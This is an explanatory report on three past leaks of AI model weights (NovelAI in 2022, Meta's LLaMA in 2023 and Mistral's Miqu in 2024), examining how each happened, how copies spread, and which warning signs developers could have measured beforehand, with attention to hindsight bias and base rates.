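# Past leaks of AI model weights and the warning signs they offered

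## What a weight leak is, and what counts as a warning sign

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and a weight leak happens when they reach people the developer had not authorized to have them. In October 2022 an intruder broke into NovelAI, a small company that sells AI-generated stories and pictures, and its image model ended up online. In March 2023 someone posted a download link for LLaMA, a language model that Meta had offered only to researchers it approved. In January 2024 an employee of a customer of the French company Mistral put one of its language models on a public website, where it became known as Miqu. The question for each leak is what anyone could have known beforehand and whether it would have justified acting.

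### Weights as files

A developer trains a model by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs are useful, then saves the numbers as ordinary files. The largest LLaMA model has 65 billion of them. At two bytes each, they take up about 130 gigabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. Anyone with the files, a compatible program and enough computing power can run the model without the developer.

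Nearly all the expense lies in producing the weights. In an interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, a security researcher at the research institute RAND, cited estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Once the weights exist, generating 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) usually costs less than half a cent. The developer's safeguards also stop working on a copy, because the company can't monitor what happens on a stranger's machine and a little further training stops the model from refusing harmful requests. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image model whose weights Stability AI deliberately published in August 2022. Users easily got round its filters against sexual images.

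The developer also cannot get the files back. BitTorrent, one of the systems through which LLaMA spread, breaks a file into pieces, and each person who downloads a piece also passes it to others, so there is no single machine to switch off. On a model-hosting site such as Hugging Face, a user uploads files to a page and anyone can download them. The site can delete the page but not the copies people have already saved. Hugging Face's *takedown-notices* (2022) include one about NovelAI from 22 November 2022. Eight days later, nearly eight weeks after the break-in, NovelAI's owner, Anlatan, was still writing to the code-hosting site GitHub about copies. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the sharing of weights irreversible in the *International AI Safety Report*.

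Quantisation, which stores each number in a model at lower precision, makes copies easier to spread. At four bits instead of sixteen, a 130-gigabyte model shrinks to about 33 gigabytes and runs on cheaper machines, usually with some loss of quality. A fingerprint, which some writers call a watermark, is a hidden mark in a copy of the weights that identifies the model's owner or the copy's recipient. Miqu had both features. In VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, Mistral's chief executive describes the leaked files as a quantised and watermarked version of an old model.

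### How weights get out

Model weights can leak when an outsider breaks in, as at NovelAI. They can also leak when someone with permission to hold a copy passes it on, as with LLaMA and Miqu, or when the developer publishes the file by mistake. Only the break-in is theft in the strict sense, which means taking the weights without permission to hold them.

Developers pass on copies of the weights through restricted releases, which give them only to approved outsiders such as researchers or early customers. Even critics see the benefit. In U.S. Senate (2023), a letter to Meta about the LLaMA leak, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote that the full model allows kinds of testing and joint development that a closed system does not readily permit. But every extra holder adds some risk. Nevo imagined fifty employees who can all read the weights, each with a 98 per cent chance of not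 stealing them. If their choices are independent, the chance that none of them steals the weights is 0.98 to the power of 50, or a little over a third, so the chance of a leak is almost two in three. The same calculation applies to fifty outside recipients. Nevo chose 98 per cent only for the sake of argument, though, and the result depends heavily on it. At 99.9 per cent, the chance of a leak falls to about 5 per cent.

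None of the three leaks came from a publishing mistake, but such a mistake exposed other valuable files in 2026. According to CPO Magazine's *Taking Stock of the Anthropic Source Code Leak*, human error during a software update exposed about 500,000 lines of Anthropic's source code, and copies spread despite the company's takedown requests. The code was for Claude Code, a programming tool that runs on Anthropic's Claude models, and the files did not include the models' weights.

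The way weights leaked determines where a warning sign could have appeared. If someone broke in, the sign would be in the developer's own security. If a recipient leaked the weights, it would be in the choice of recipients and the terms they accepted. If the company released the weights by mistake, it would be in the company's process for publishing files.

People also speak of theft when no weights have been taken. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) summarises Anthropic's accusation that Chinese firms used large networks of accounts to extract Claude's capabilities. Firms that do this collect a model's answers and can train an imitation on them, but the weights stay on the maker's servers. The maker can close the accounts, whereas it has no such remedy once someone else has a copy of the weights. This unauthorised use matters, but it is not a weight leak and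 has different warning signs, such as odd patterns of account traffic.

### From warning sign to indicator

A warning sign is a fact that someone could have observed before a leak and that made the leak more likely. It becomes an indicator once someone measures it regularly and sets a threshold for action.

Car tyres have both leading and lagging indicators of failure. A garage measures the tread at each inspection, and in much of Europe the law requires a new tyre once the tread wears below 1.6 millimetres. Tread depth is a leading indicator because it falls before the tyre fails. Air pressure after a puncture is a lagging indicator because it drops only once the damage has begun, though a driver who notices quickly may still stop in time. If a tyre wears below the legal limit but would have run safely for another year, the warning is a false alarm.

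A leading indicator of a weight leak changes before the leak, while a lagging indicator changes only once the weights are being copied or spread. A false alarm occurs when an indicator passes its threshold but no leak follows. If a developer cancels a release because of a false alarm, researchers who would have kept the model secure don't get to use it. False alarms are also hard to count, because a warning that prompts someone to act may prevent the leak and then look like a false alarm.

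Four questions help to separate a warning that could have been useful from a detail that only looks telling afterwards:

1. Was the sign visible before the copy was public?
2. Could someone able to act see it?
3. Could anyone have set a threshold in advance?
4. Would the sign have stayed below that threshold for releases that did not leak?

Many signs of a leak come too late to count as warnings. The number of people sharing a torrent may climb steeply, but only after the weights are public. A fingerprint can identify the careless recipient only after someone has found the leaked copy. It also matters who sees the sign. A customer may know that its staff copy files onto personal machines, while the developer, which could have declined to send the files, does not.

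A warning sign needs a specific threshold, such as "more than fifty recipients" rather than "too many recipients". The developer should be able to write it down before the release, because anyone who chooses the number after a leak can always choose one that the leak exceeds. Most candidate warning signs will probably fail the comparison with releases that did not leak. For example, every restricted release puts files on computers that the developer does not control, so a warning based on that fact would apply to all of them.

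### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see a past event as more predictable than it was. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003; first published in 1975) tested for it among students in Israel. They read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and saw four possible outcomes. One group got no further information. Four other groups read the same passage with a final sentence that gave one of the outcomes as the true one. This outcome was different for each group, so three of the four got a false one. All the students then estimated, from the passage, how likely each outcome had been.

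People who were told that an outcome had happened rated it as more likely in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average. In one run, students who were told no outcome gave the British a 33.8 per cent chance of victory, compared with 57.2 per cent among students who were told that the British had won. False reports also raised estimates. The estimated chance of a Gurkha victory rose from 21.3 to 38.4 per cent among students who believed it had happened.

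Hearing the outcome also changed which facts seemed to matter, and this is the more troubling result for warning signs. According to one sentence in the passage, British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students in another run rated this sentence's relevance on a seven-point scale. They gave it 5.78 if they had heard of a British victory, 4.11 if they had heard of a Gurkha victory and 4.28 if they had heard no outcome.

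Fischhoff asked 80 more students who had been told the outcome to answer as they would have without knowing it. In 13 of 16 comparisons, they still rated the reported outcome more likely than uninformed students had, by an average of 9.2 points. In a third experiment, students who knew the outcome guessed the estimates of others who did not, and the gap was 8.7 points.

Anyone who says what a developer ought to have foreseen is attempting much the same thing. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter on the attack on Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." CyberScoop reported that Meta had said at launch that it would approve researchers for LLaMA case by case. Nevo, speaking after the leak, recalled the company giving the model to pretty much anyone who asked nicely. The senators wrote three months after the leak that the model had "predictably"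 appeared on BitTorrent and that Meta "should have known" it would spread. They may well have been right, but a letter from June 2023 cannot establish what was predictable in February. A forecast made in February would be much better evidence.

Researchers disagree about how strong hindsight bias is. FORRT's catalogue of repeated studies lists one successful replication and two failures in its entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. The successful one, by Chen and colleagues (2021), had 890 participants and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and a pooled effect of only 0.12. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17. So it would be a mistake to dismiss every claim of foreseeability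 as bias.

Outcomes can also be useful evidence. Fischhoff grants that someone who has seen several similar wars may properly revise the odds after seeing another. By the same reasoning, the LLaMA leak gave Mistral evidence in January 2024 that Meta had lacked in February 2023.

### Why leaks alone mislead

Even an unbiased observer would misjudge warning signs by studying only leaks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers make 100 restricted releases and three leak. All three went to university researchers, but so did 80 of the 97 that did not leak. Treating university recipients as a warning sign would flag 83 releases, of which only three leaked.

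Suppose a rarer sign, such as the developer keeping no list of who held a copy, was present in two of the leaks and four of the other releases. Treating a missing list as a warning would miss one leak, but it would flag only six releases, two of them correctly. This makes it a much better indicator than the more common sign, but an observer who looks only at leaks will rank it second.

The real numbers are less favourable than the invented ones. Three leaks are too few to yield a reliable rate for anything, and a release counted as "did not leak" may have leaked undetected. The leaks of NovelAI's model, LLaMA and Miqu became known because somebody put the files where the public could find them. A spy would have no reason to do that. In the SolarWinds hack, which Nevo recounted, intruders used a software supplier's updates to get into more than 200 organisations and had about 14 months of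 access before anyone caught them. A developer that lost its weights this way might go on counting the release as one that did not leak.

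## NovelAI, October 2022: a break-in at a small company

NovelAI learned of its leak quickly because strangers were sharing the files within about a day. Its owner, Anlatan, had formed sixteen months earlier, in June 2021, and had just added anime-style image generation to its story service. The leak was a theft in the strict sense, although some security experts have since written that no theft of model weights is confirmed.

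### The launch and the break-in

NovelAI opened its image generator on 3 October 2022, according to Nieman Lab's *AI-generated art sparks furious backlash from Japan's anime community* (2022). Traffic surged, largely from Japan and South Korea, and NovelAI had to pause the service for emergency maintenance. Nieman Lab attributes the pause to both the traffic and a hacking incident, but gives no date for the pause or the hack. The maintenance may have been partly a response to the break-in, so it should not be counted as an earlier warning sign.

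NovelAI dated the break-in to 6 October. It said that its GitHub and "secondary" repositories, which store a project's files and their past versions, had been breached, and that proprietary software and source code for its services had leaked. It did not explain what the secondary repositories were or mention model weights by name. By 7 October, users of the message board 4chan were sharing the files by torrent, though that date comes from users' accounts, not from the company.

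NovelAI has never published how the intruder got in. Forum users have offered theories, but none with evidence an outsider could check. Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of Stability AI, said only that someone had stolen the code from NovelAI's system, according to imaginAIry's *Q&A with Emad Mostaque*, the transcript of a session with users that October. A stolen access token, which works like a password for software, is a reasonable guess because it is a common way into code repositories. In May 2026, an intruder used stolen credentials to copy about 3,800 of GitHub's own repositories, according to Sophos' *GitHub internal repositories breached*.

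### What the files contained

Anlatan's later complaints were more specific than its announcement. In complaints to Google in November, it referred to leaked checkpoint files, which are saved copies of a model's weights. In a notice to GitHub on 30 November (GitHub, 2022), it accused a user of distributing "our model and development code" and identified a copied piece of its server software, which it called hydra.

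The leak also included hypernetworks, add-on networks much smaller than the main model that push it towards a particular style or subject. An image model uses the user's written prompt repeatedly as it forms a picture. These hypernetworks adjust what the model takes from the prompt each time, without changing the main weights. They are useless without the model, so anyone who wanted NovelAI's full range of styles needed both.

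The code was also valuable because it showed how NovelAI had trained the model. *NovelAI Diffusion V3*, a guide written by a user, draws on the code to explain the model's behavior. NovelAI had removed comic pages and the labels naming each artist from the training data. It had captioned each picture with a shuffled selection of the tags that users had given it on the image site Danbooru. A competitor could have reused those choices without using the weights.

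All this was easy to copy. NovelAI had built its model on Stable Diffusion, which Mostaque described as a two-gigabyte file. A file that size takes less than three minutes to download on an ordinary 100-megabit connection, compared with nearly three hours for the largest LLaMA model.

### One login for code and weights

Developers often keep weights outside the code repository because Git, the software behind GitHub, handles very large files poorly. But the servers still have to load the weights, so the code contains the address where they are stored and sometimes the access key as well. Anyone who copies the code may therefore have everything needed to download the model.

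As an invented example, suppose a thief has a 2 per cent chance each year of stealing any given login. If one login opens both the code and the weights, the chance of losing the weights through it is 2 per cent. If the weights require a second login, and the two thefts are independent, the chance falls to 0.02 × 0.02, or one in 2,500. But if the second login is stored in the code, stealing the first gives the thief both, and the chance is 2 per cent again.

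NovelAI's announcement is consistent with the intruder having found either the weights themselves or a means of accessing them in a code repository. In both cases, the model's security depended on the security of the company's code storage.

### How outsiders made the files usable

A developer known as AUTOMATIC1111 already maintained a free interface for Stable Diffusion that people with no background in computing could use. After the leak, he added support for hypernetworks, which made it work with NovelAI's files. According to novelai.dev's *新闻*, a news log in a Chinese users' guide, by 10 October an updated version could start on a graphics card with only 4 gigabytes of memory. A day later, five days after the break-in, users could train their own hypernetworks, and a new setting brought the interface's pictures close to those of NovelAI's paid service.

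Stability AI's community managers asked AUTOMATIC1111 to remove the hypernetwork support. They told him that NovelAI's developers believed the code must have come from the leak. He refused, saying that he had written it himself from older published research, that NovelAI had not invented hypernetworks, and that NovelAI had used some of his code. The managers then banned him from Stability's Discord server.

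Mostaque said he approved the ban after reading public and private messages. He refused to support leaked models, citing safety and the legal risk to users. He conceded that NovelAI had also copied code, but said it withdrew the code and apologised as soon as someone pointed this out. It is unclear from the public record who was right about the hypernetwork code.

It hardly affected the model's spread. Stability did not ask GitHub to remove the interface, and Mostaque told users they were free to set up communities elsewhere. On 13 October the interface disappeared from the pinned guide on Reddit's Stable Diffusion forum, but novelai.dev still carried advice to download the latest version every day.

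Mostaque also said that NovelAI had been about to publish its improvements to Stable Diffusion anyway, and he believed it would have done so the following week. On 11 October the company posted *NovelAI Improvements on Stable Diffusion*, which explains several of its changes to the model and its training. If he was right, NovelAI lost fewer secret methods in the theft than it first appears. He did not suggest that the company had planned to release the weights.

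### The takedown notices

Download links were failing by 19 October, and novelai.dev asked readers with spare capacity to host backups. The takedown notices that are still public date from November. Two were sent to Google on 12 November about notebooks distributing the leaked checkpoints on Colab, Google's service for running code in a browser. An anonymous user posted their text in a Hugging Face discussion, *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, with links to a public archive of such notices.

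The notices to Hugging Face and GitHub followed later that month. The GitHub notice was Anlatan's second complaint about the same user. The notice also listed 23 copies of the repository made by other users, most with "NovelAI-4chan-lowvram" in their names. "Lowvram" means a version for graphics cards with little memory. The repository's front page linked to downloads of the leaked software, so removing the repository would cut off only one path to the files.

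In its notice to GitHub, Anlatan answered "No" when asked on GitHub's form whether it had "any technological measures in place to control access" to the work. That answer is not evidence of how well NovelAI guarded its systems on 6 October. The question is there because American copyright law treats breaking a digital lock as a separate wrong from copying, and the form links to GitHub's guidance on complaints of that kind. Whoever filled in the form was most likely complaining only about copying. Elsewhere in the notice, Anlatan wrote that the user had no authorisation to access the repository holding the original code, which implies some restriction on access.

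### Models descended from the leak

Users soon began merging the leaked model with others. To merge two models of the same design, a program averages each pair of corresponding weights, so 0.2 and 0.6 become 0.4 in an equal blend. This takes minutes and needs no training. After three equal merges in a row, each with a different unrelated model, NovelAI's weights make up an eighth of the final model, and none of its files match the leaked ones.

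This makes claims of descent hard to check. The anonymous user who posted the notices to Google was accusing the makers of Anything v3, an anime model, of infringement. Other users called the post spam and denied that Anlatan had sent the model's makers any notice, and the notices themselves concern the Colab notebooks. The discussion *Was the leaked NAI model, or a merge containing it, the base* provides better evidence about another model. That model's creator wrote that the leaked model was not the base but could have come in through a merge. The creator had forgotten which models went into the mix and could not confirm it.

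In August 2024 NovelAI released its oldest anime model on Hugging Face as *nai-anime-v1-full*, free for research and personal use. By then the weights had lost most of their commercial value because NovelAI had released two newer generations. A copy labelled as the leaked model, named *animefull latest*, was still on the same site that year, with 64 downloads in a month.

### What NovelAI could have seen

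The surge of interest at launch is on record, and anyone could see it, including the intruder. NovelAI also had reason to know that people wanted files like these, because, as Mostaque recalled, Stable Diffusion's own weights had leaked when Stability shared them with academics. A company could set a traffic threshold in advance, such as ten times the expected level, but every successful launch would cross it. NovelAI released a second image model and then, in November 2023, a third. According to *NovelAI Diffusion V3*, the second never leaked, and the guide's author, still updating it in October 2024, knew of no way to run the third outside NovelAI's service. Although the break-in came three days after launch, nobody has shown that the two were connected. The method of entry is unknown, so the intruder could have had access for weeks.

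Some unusual copying from the repositories must have occurred, since the files leaked, but NovelAI has published no logs. The copying would have been a very late warning. Ducklin reported in *GitHub code-signing certificates stolen (but will be revoked this week)* that when an intruder with a stolen token copied some of GitHub's own repositories that December, GitHub noticed the next day. Slack learned of a similar theft after two days (Slack, 2022). At that speed, NovelAI would have noticed at about the time the torrent appeared. An automatic block might have acted sooner, but it would have been hard to rely on during launch week. A company adding servers to meet a surge in demand copies its own weights repeatedly, so a two-gigabyte download would hardly stand out.

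There is no record of how many credentials NovelAI had or how old they were. The company could have counted them and set a rule, such as allowing no token that was older than 90 days or that opened every repository. It is unknown whether NovelAI would have broken that rule, or whether a credential was involved in the break-in. This warning sign is plausible because of what happened to other companies, but the NovelAI case adds no evidence for it.

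Storing weights within reach of the code is the strongest candidate for a useful warning sign. It is on record that the intruder entered code repositories and that the model leaked with the code. It is a natural inference, but still an inference, that a single credential opened both. The company's engineers could have seen this arrangement months before the launch and could have changed it. The threshold is also easy to write down, because no login should open both the code and the weights except those of a few named administrators.

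It is much less clear that the sign would distinguish NovelAI from developers whose weights did not leak. Many small companies probably stored their models the same way in 2022 without a leak, though nobody has counted them. NovelAI's later models don't provide a useful comparison either, because the company has not said whether it changed its storage after the break-in. The sign is therefore a poor basis for predicting that NovelAI would lose its model that October.

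But a developer can justify a precaution that takes little work even without a good prediction. Cancelling the launch over a false alarm would have left NovelAI without its new product, while moving the weights to separate storage and taking the key out of the code would have taken a small team only some days.

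## Meta's LLaMA, March 2023: a copy passed on by an approved recipient

Meta emailed a private download link for LLaMA to each person it approved, and six days after the release someone who had received one shared the model on 4chan. Because the leak didn't require a break-in, any warning sign would have been in how Meta chose its recipients or in what it could see of their downloads. Whether Meta would have acted on a warning is also less clear than it is for NovelAI, because the scientists who built LLaMA had wanted to release it openly from the start.

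### The release

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 as four models with between 7 billion and 65 billion parameters, or learned numbers. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the company invited applications from academics, people in government and civil society organisations, and industrial research laboratories anywhere in the world. It would decide each case separately. The licence allowed only non-commercial research, and Meta said it had chosen these terms to prevent misuse.

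Applicants filled in a Google form. Meta emailed each person it approved a unique download link, which a short script used to fetch the files from Meta's servers. In principle, the company could therefore tell one recipient's downloads from another's.

Meta has published a figure for requests for access to LLaMA but apparently none for approvals. Meta (2023), announcing the model's successor that July, mentioned more than 100,000 requests. In December The New York Times (2023) reported that the company had released LLaMA to 4,000 outside researchers. These figures don't give a reliable approval rate for the period before the leak, because many of the requests may have come after the leak made LLaMA famous, and Meta may have approved some of the 4,000 researchers after the leak too. The most important figure, the number of people who held a copy when the model leaked, is not public.

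### The leak

A user called llamanon posted the first public copy as a torrent on 4chan's technology board, in a thread where users tried out AI chatbots. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* and CyberScoop both date the post to Friday 3 March. But Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* puts it at about 9:45 p.m. in India on Thursday 2 March, which was 11:15 a.m. in New York. The earlier date is the better one, since a reporter who gives the hour has probably seen the post, and the other outlets may have dated the leak from when the link spread beyond 4chan.

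Someone then took the joke to Meta's own GitHub page for LLaMA by opening a pull request, a proposed edit that anyone can submit and the project's owner may accept or ignore. It was titled "save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently" and put the torrent link next to Meta's application form. The pull request also publicized the link. In *Running LLaMA 7B and 13B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro*, a guide to running the model on a laptop, the programmer Simon Willison told readers they could either fill in Meta's form or use the link in "this cheeky pull request".

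The torrent included the download script, which by mistake still contained llamanon's private link. Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher, described finding it in an interview transcript he later posted under his username, shawwn (2023). He had started the torrent but didn't want to wait the 16 hours or more it would take, so he began looking through the files that had already arrived and came across the link. It still worked, and it downloaded the model straight from Meta at up to 220 megabytes a second, compared with about 11 for the torrent. Presser wrote a script that used the link and publicized it.

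His download also helped to show that the leak was real. When he opened the files from Meta in a torrent program, the program accepted them as identical to the leaked ones. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, separately compared the leaked model with the version Meta had distributed and told The Verge that they matched.

Presser recalled that Meta shut off the link within two hours of his announcing it, but his own records suggest that it may have taken longer. He posted the announcement on Twitter at 10:35 p.m. US Central time on Saturday, 4 March, according to the timestamp encoded in the tweet's ID. He noted the closure at 2:43 a.m. on *llama-dl*, the page where he offered the download under the username shawwn. Meta therefore took between two and four hours.

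By 3:58 a.m. Presser had copied everything to Cloudflare R2, a storage service that doesn't charge for downloads. Most hosts charge by the gigabyte, so giving away a thousand copies, or 235 terabytes, would be expensive. Downloading a full copy from R2 took him 98 minutes, which was slower than from Meta's servers but several times faster than the torrent. His announcement had more than 140,000 views within days, and he assumed that thousands of people had downloaded the model.

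### An alarm on the download link

Meta could have counted how much data it sent through each link. The four models together came to about 235 gigabytes. At 220 megabytes a second, one copy would take about 18 minutes. The copy that Presser timed took 19 minutes and 21 seconds.

Suppose Meta had set an alarm to go off once any link had delivered two full copies, about 470 gigabytes. A recipient needs only one copy, and the second allows for a failed download or another computer. Llamanon downloads one copy, as Meta has permitted, which brings the link's total to 235 gigabytes. Llamanon then makes the torrent, but the total doesn't change because nobody using the torrent downloads from Meta. Two days later Presser tries the link. If nobody else has used it in the meantime, the alarm goes off as his download finishes and the total reaches 470 gigabytes.

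Presser says he told others only after he had the model. With an alarm, Meta might therefore have closed the link before anyone else heard of it, hours earlier than it did. But the torrent would already have been public for two and a half days, and Presser would still have had a complete copy to put on Cloudflare.

Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because an alarm at one full copy would flag every recipient who downloaded the whole set. It would have caught llamanon's download, but possibly with thousands of false alarms for that one leak. An alarm based on gigabytes also works badly for the smallest model, which is only 13.5 GB. Thirty-four people could download it through one link without reaching the 470 GB threshold. Meta could fix this by counting how often each file was downloaded, but it still would not know what a recipient did with a permitted copy.

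Meta could probably also look up whom it had sent the private link to, and Presser expected it to do so. The company refused to answer The Verge's questions about where the leak had come from.

### Meta's response

Meta did not deny the leak. In a statement quoted in Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, a spokesperson said the company had shared LLaMA the same way it had shared its earlier large language models. The spokesperson conceded that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but said Meta still believed its approach balanced responsibility and openness. Fortune (2023) reported that the company would not give up its open research practices.

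Users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta sent takedown requests, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. In one notice to GitHub, quoted by Vice, Meta called a user's copy an unauthorised distribution of its property. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, shared the notice and warned people not to upload the weights. The torrent was still available days later.

The leak left researchers who kept to Meta's terms worse off than people who ignored them. A team at Stanford University had trained Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that follows instructions. The team held back Alpaca's weights while it discussed their release with Meta, even though anyone could download the leaked LLaMA weights. Stella Biderman, who directs the non-profit AI laboratory EleutherAI, told The Verge that the leak would probably reduce trust between companies and the academics they share models with, and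 make releases harder.

Three months later, on 6 June, U.S. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley wrote to Meta to ask what it had done before the release to estimate the chance of LLaMA reaching people it had not authorised. They asked how many researchers it had approved, by what criteria, and with what technical and administrative safeguards. They also asked whether Meta had considered keeping the model on its own machines and letting researchers use it there, which would have left no copies to leak. The senators set a deadline of 15 June.

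Those answers would settle much of the uncertainty about LLaMA's warning signs, but Meta does not appear to have published a reply. VentureBeat reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, declined to comment and reaffirmed the company's commitment to open science.

The senators wrote that Meta "appears to have failed to conduct any meaningful risk assessment". They were judging mainly from the sparse documents published with the model, and The New York Times has since reported a fierce internal debate before the release. People at Meta did discuss how others might misuse an open model. It is still unknown whether anyone there estimated the chance that a restricted model would leak.

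### Which signs Meta could have used

Reuse of download links does well on most of the four questions that distinguish a useful warning sign from one recognized only in hindsight. Meta could detect it and set a numerical threshold for it, and would probably have found it rare among honest recipients. But there is no evidence that anyone reused llamanon's link before the torrent appeared, so in this case the sign came too late.

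People talked openly about sharing LLaMA early on, and some of that talk came from Meta. Marginal Revolution's *New Facebook/Meta LLMs* (2023) records that Guillaume Lample, one of LLaMA's creators, tweeted on the day of the release that the weights for all the models were "open and available". Meta's announcement said that the company was "publicly releasing" LLaMA, a few paragraphs before explaining that people would have to apply. Presser later argued that Meta was unlikely to go after people for using something it advertised as open source. Such loose language may well have made a leak feel less like a breach of trust, but it would have been hard to set a threshold for when to treat it as a warning sign. A recipient announcing a plan to post the weights would have been a far better sign, but there is no record of one.

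Anyone could also see that the model was small for its abilities. On the day of the release, Willison's *Introducing LLaMA* quoted Meta's research paper as saying that the 13-billion-parameter version "can be run on a single GPU" (graphics processor). Users lowered the hardware requirements within days. At first even the smallest model needed nearly 30 gigabytes of graphics memory, according to Analytics India Magazine, but people then got it running on one ordinary gaming card by quantising it, which means storing its numbers at lower precision. At one byte per number, even the largest model fits on a single 80-gigabyte data-centre card, and a user whom shawwn quotes was renting one for $1.50 an hour.

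A model's size affects how many people want a copy, but it doesn't give them a way to get one. Developers had published many smaller models openly, so a rule based on size alone would mostly pick out models that are easy to use.

Public demand has the same weakness. Meta could count requests as they came in and could have set a limit, but any popular release would exceed it, as NovelAI's launch traffic would have. Comparing demand with supply might work better. The published totals work out at 25 requests for every approved researcher, and people stuck in a queue have a reason to look for another way in. Whoever opened the pull request was making fun of this queue. However, the totals are from months later, so they don't show how long the queue was on 2 March.

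The depth of Meta's vetting is closer to the cause of the leak. According to a New York Times article that the NZ Herald reprinted in May 2023, people gave Meta their email address and could download the model once the company had vetted them. How thorough the vetting was is disputed. Reddit users said that Meta gave access without much questioning, according to The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMA leak*, and the vetting and safeguards "appear to have been minimal", according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's press release *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023). Neither the Reddit users nor the senators had seen Meta's records. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that a software engineer who used 4chan said his copy was a legitimate download. This suggests that at least one approved copy was already in the hands of a 4chan user, though it is no evidence that he was involved in the leak.

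Heavy demand makes careful vetting harder. At ten minutes each, 100,000 requests would take one person eight or nine years of full-time work. A company facing that many must hire many reviewers, keep most applicants waiting more than a few days, or look at each form very briefly. Meta could have measured the load on its reviewers from the first morning. It could, for example, have set a minimum time per application or required a named person at the applicant's institution to vouch for them, and stopped sending links whenever its staff couldn't meet that standard.

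Stricter vetting might have stopped llamanon if llamanon lied on the application form, since a phone call to the university might have exposed the lie. But a credentials check would not have caught a genuine researcher with a real reason to want the model. Meta spoke of people trying to "circumvent the approval process", which may have meant that someone lied on the form or only that people were getting the files without applying.

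The remaining sign is the number of recipients, which matters even when each of them looks trustworthy. Meta knew the number from day to day, controlled it completely and could have set a limit before sending the first email. Of the six signs, this one is the best on timing, visibility and having a clear threshold. But if Meta had set the limit at 1,000 and had approved only 800 people by 2 March, the leak would have happened before the limit was reached. And 4,000 recipients is a warning sign only if restricted releases that stayed secure had far fewer.

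### Whether a warning would have changed anything

If Meta had set such a limit and exceeded it on 27 February, someone at the company would still have had to stop approving people, and there are good reasons to doubt that anyone would have.

According to The New York Times, scientists in Paris working under Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, had built the model intending to release it as open source. Meta's legal and policy teams objected that people with bad intentions might use it and that Meta would get the blame. The chief legal officer, Jennifer Newstead, told Zuckerberg that an open approach could attract regulators. Zuckerberg wanted to get a project out fast, and Meta then released the model to researchers. Meta also had a precedent in the Stable Diffusion leak the year before.

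Meta's later behaviour supports the same conclusion. In May LeCun told The New York Times that "the platform that will win will be the open one". In June, as The Decoder's *Meta is a leader in open-source AI* describes, Zuckerberg defended open release by arguing that current systems were still limited, though he conceded that superintelligent AI would call for a rethink. In July Meta published the weights of Llama 2 for anyone to download, free for research and commercial use. It probably would not have done so if the leak of the first model had worried it much.

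Some evidence goes against this. Meta closed the link within hours and sent takedown requests, although a company may want to protect its copyright even if it doesn't much mind who runs the model. Meta's July policy on Llama 2 also came after the leak, when keeping the weights among researchers had already failed once, so it can't show what Meta would have accepted in February.

The most likely explanation is that Meta preferred LLaMA not to leak but was unwilling to give up much to prevent it. If so, a warning sign would have achieved nothing if the proposed response was to cancel the release. It would have had a better chance if the response was small, such as pausing approvals for a day while staff telephoned a sample of applicants' institutions. Even that is uncertain, because Zuckerberg, who could have stopped the release, went ahead despite a warning from Meta's own lawyers weeks earlier,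 though they were worried more about misuse and regulators than about a leak.

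## Mistral's Miqu, January 2024: a copy released by a customer's employee

Like LLaMA, Miqu leaked after its developer had given copies to chosen recipients. Meta had approved individual researchers and sent each one a personal link, but Mistral dealt with companies, so it could choose a customer without knowing which of the customer's employees could open the files. Mistral also had more reason than most developers to expect a leak, because one of its co-founders, Guillaume Lample, had helped create LLaMA before leaving Meta.

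### From upload to confirmation

A user called Miqu Dev uploaded the model to Hugging Face on or about 28 January 2024, and an anonymous 4chan user posted a link the same day, according to VentureBeat. The upload page, miqudev's *miqu-1-70b*, had three files of 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 gigabytes, which held the same model quantised to nominally two, four and five bits per number. At sixteen bits, the model would have taken up about 140 gigabytes.

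People on AI chat servers soon argued about where Miqu came from. AI News' *RWKV "Eagle" v5* (2024), a digest of that weekend's conversations, mentions three theories. Miqu might be a leaked copy of Mistral Medium, the company's best model, which outsiders could use only through Mistral's own service. It might be an imitation trained on Mistral Medium's answers, or a version of Meta's Llama 2 with extra training. Others suspected a publicity stunt by Mistral. This was reasonable because in December the company had released another model, Mixtral, by tweeting a torrent link without explanation, as Willison recounts in *Mixtral of experts*.

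Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed the leak on X on 31 January, shortly before 6 p.m. in Paris, judging by the timestamp in the post's ID. By then a user called 152334H had converted the five-bit file back to sixteen bits. The conversion can't restore the detail that quantisation removed, but it puts the model in a format that ordinary training and merging tools can read.

### How outsiders identified the model

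The earliest clues came from the uploader, miqudev. The name "miqu" looks like a contraction of "Mistral quantised", as Second State (2024) and others pointed out. The model's description, miqudev's *miqu 70b*, also gave Mistral's prompt format, the set of markers that separate a user's messages from the model's answers. A model usually works best with the markers it saw in training.

Neither clue was strong. Anyone who wanted attention could have chosen the name and typed "Mistral" into the description. The format didn't help distinguish Mistral from Llama 2, because Llama 2's chat version uses nearly the same markers.

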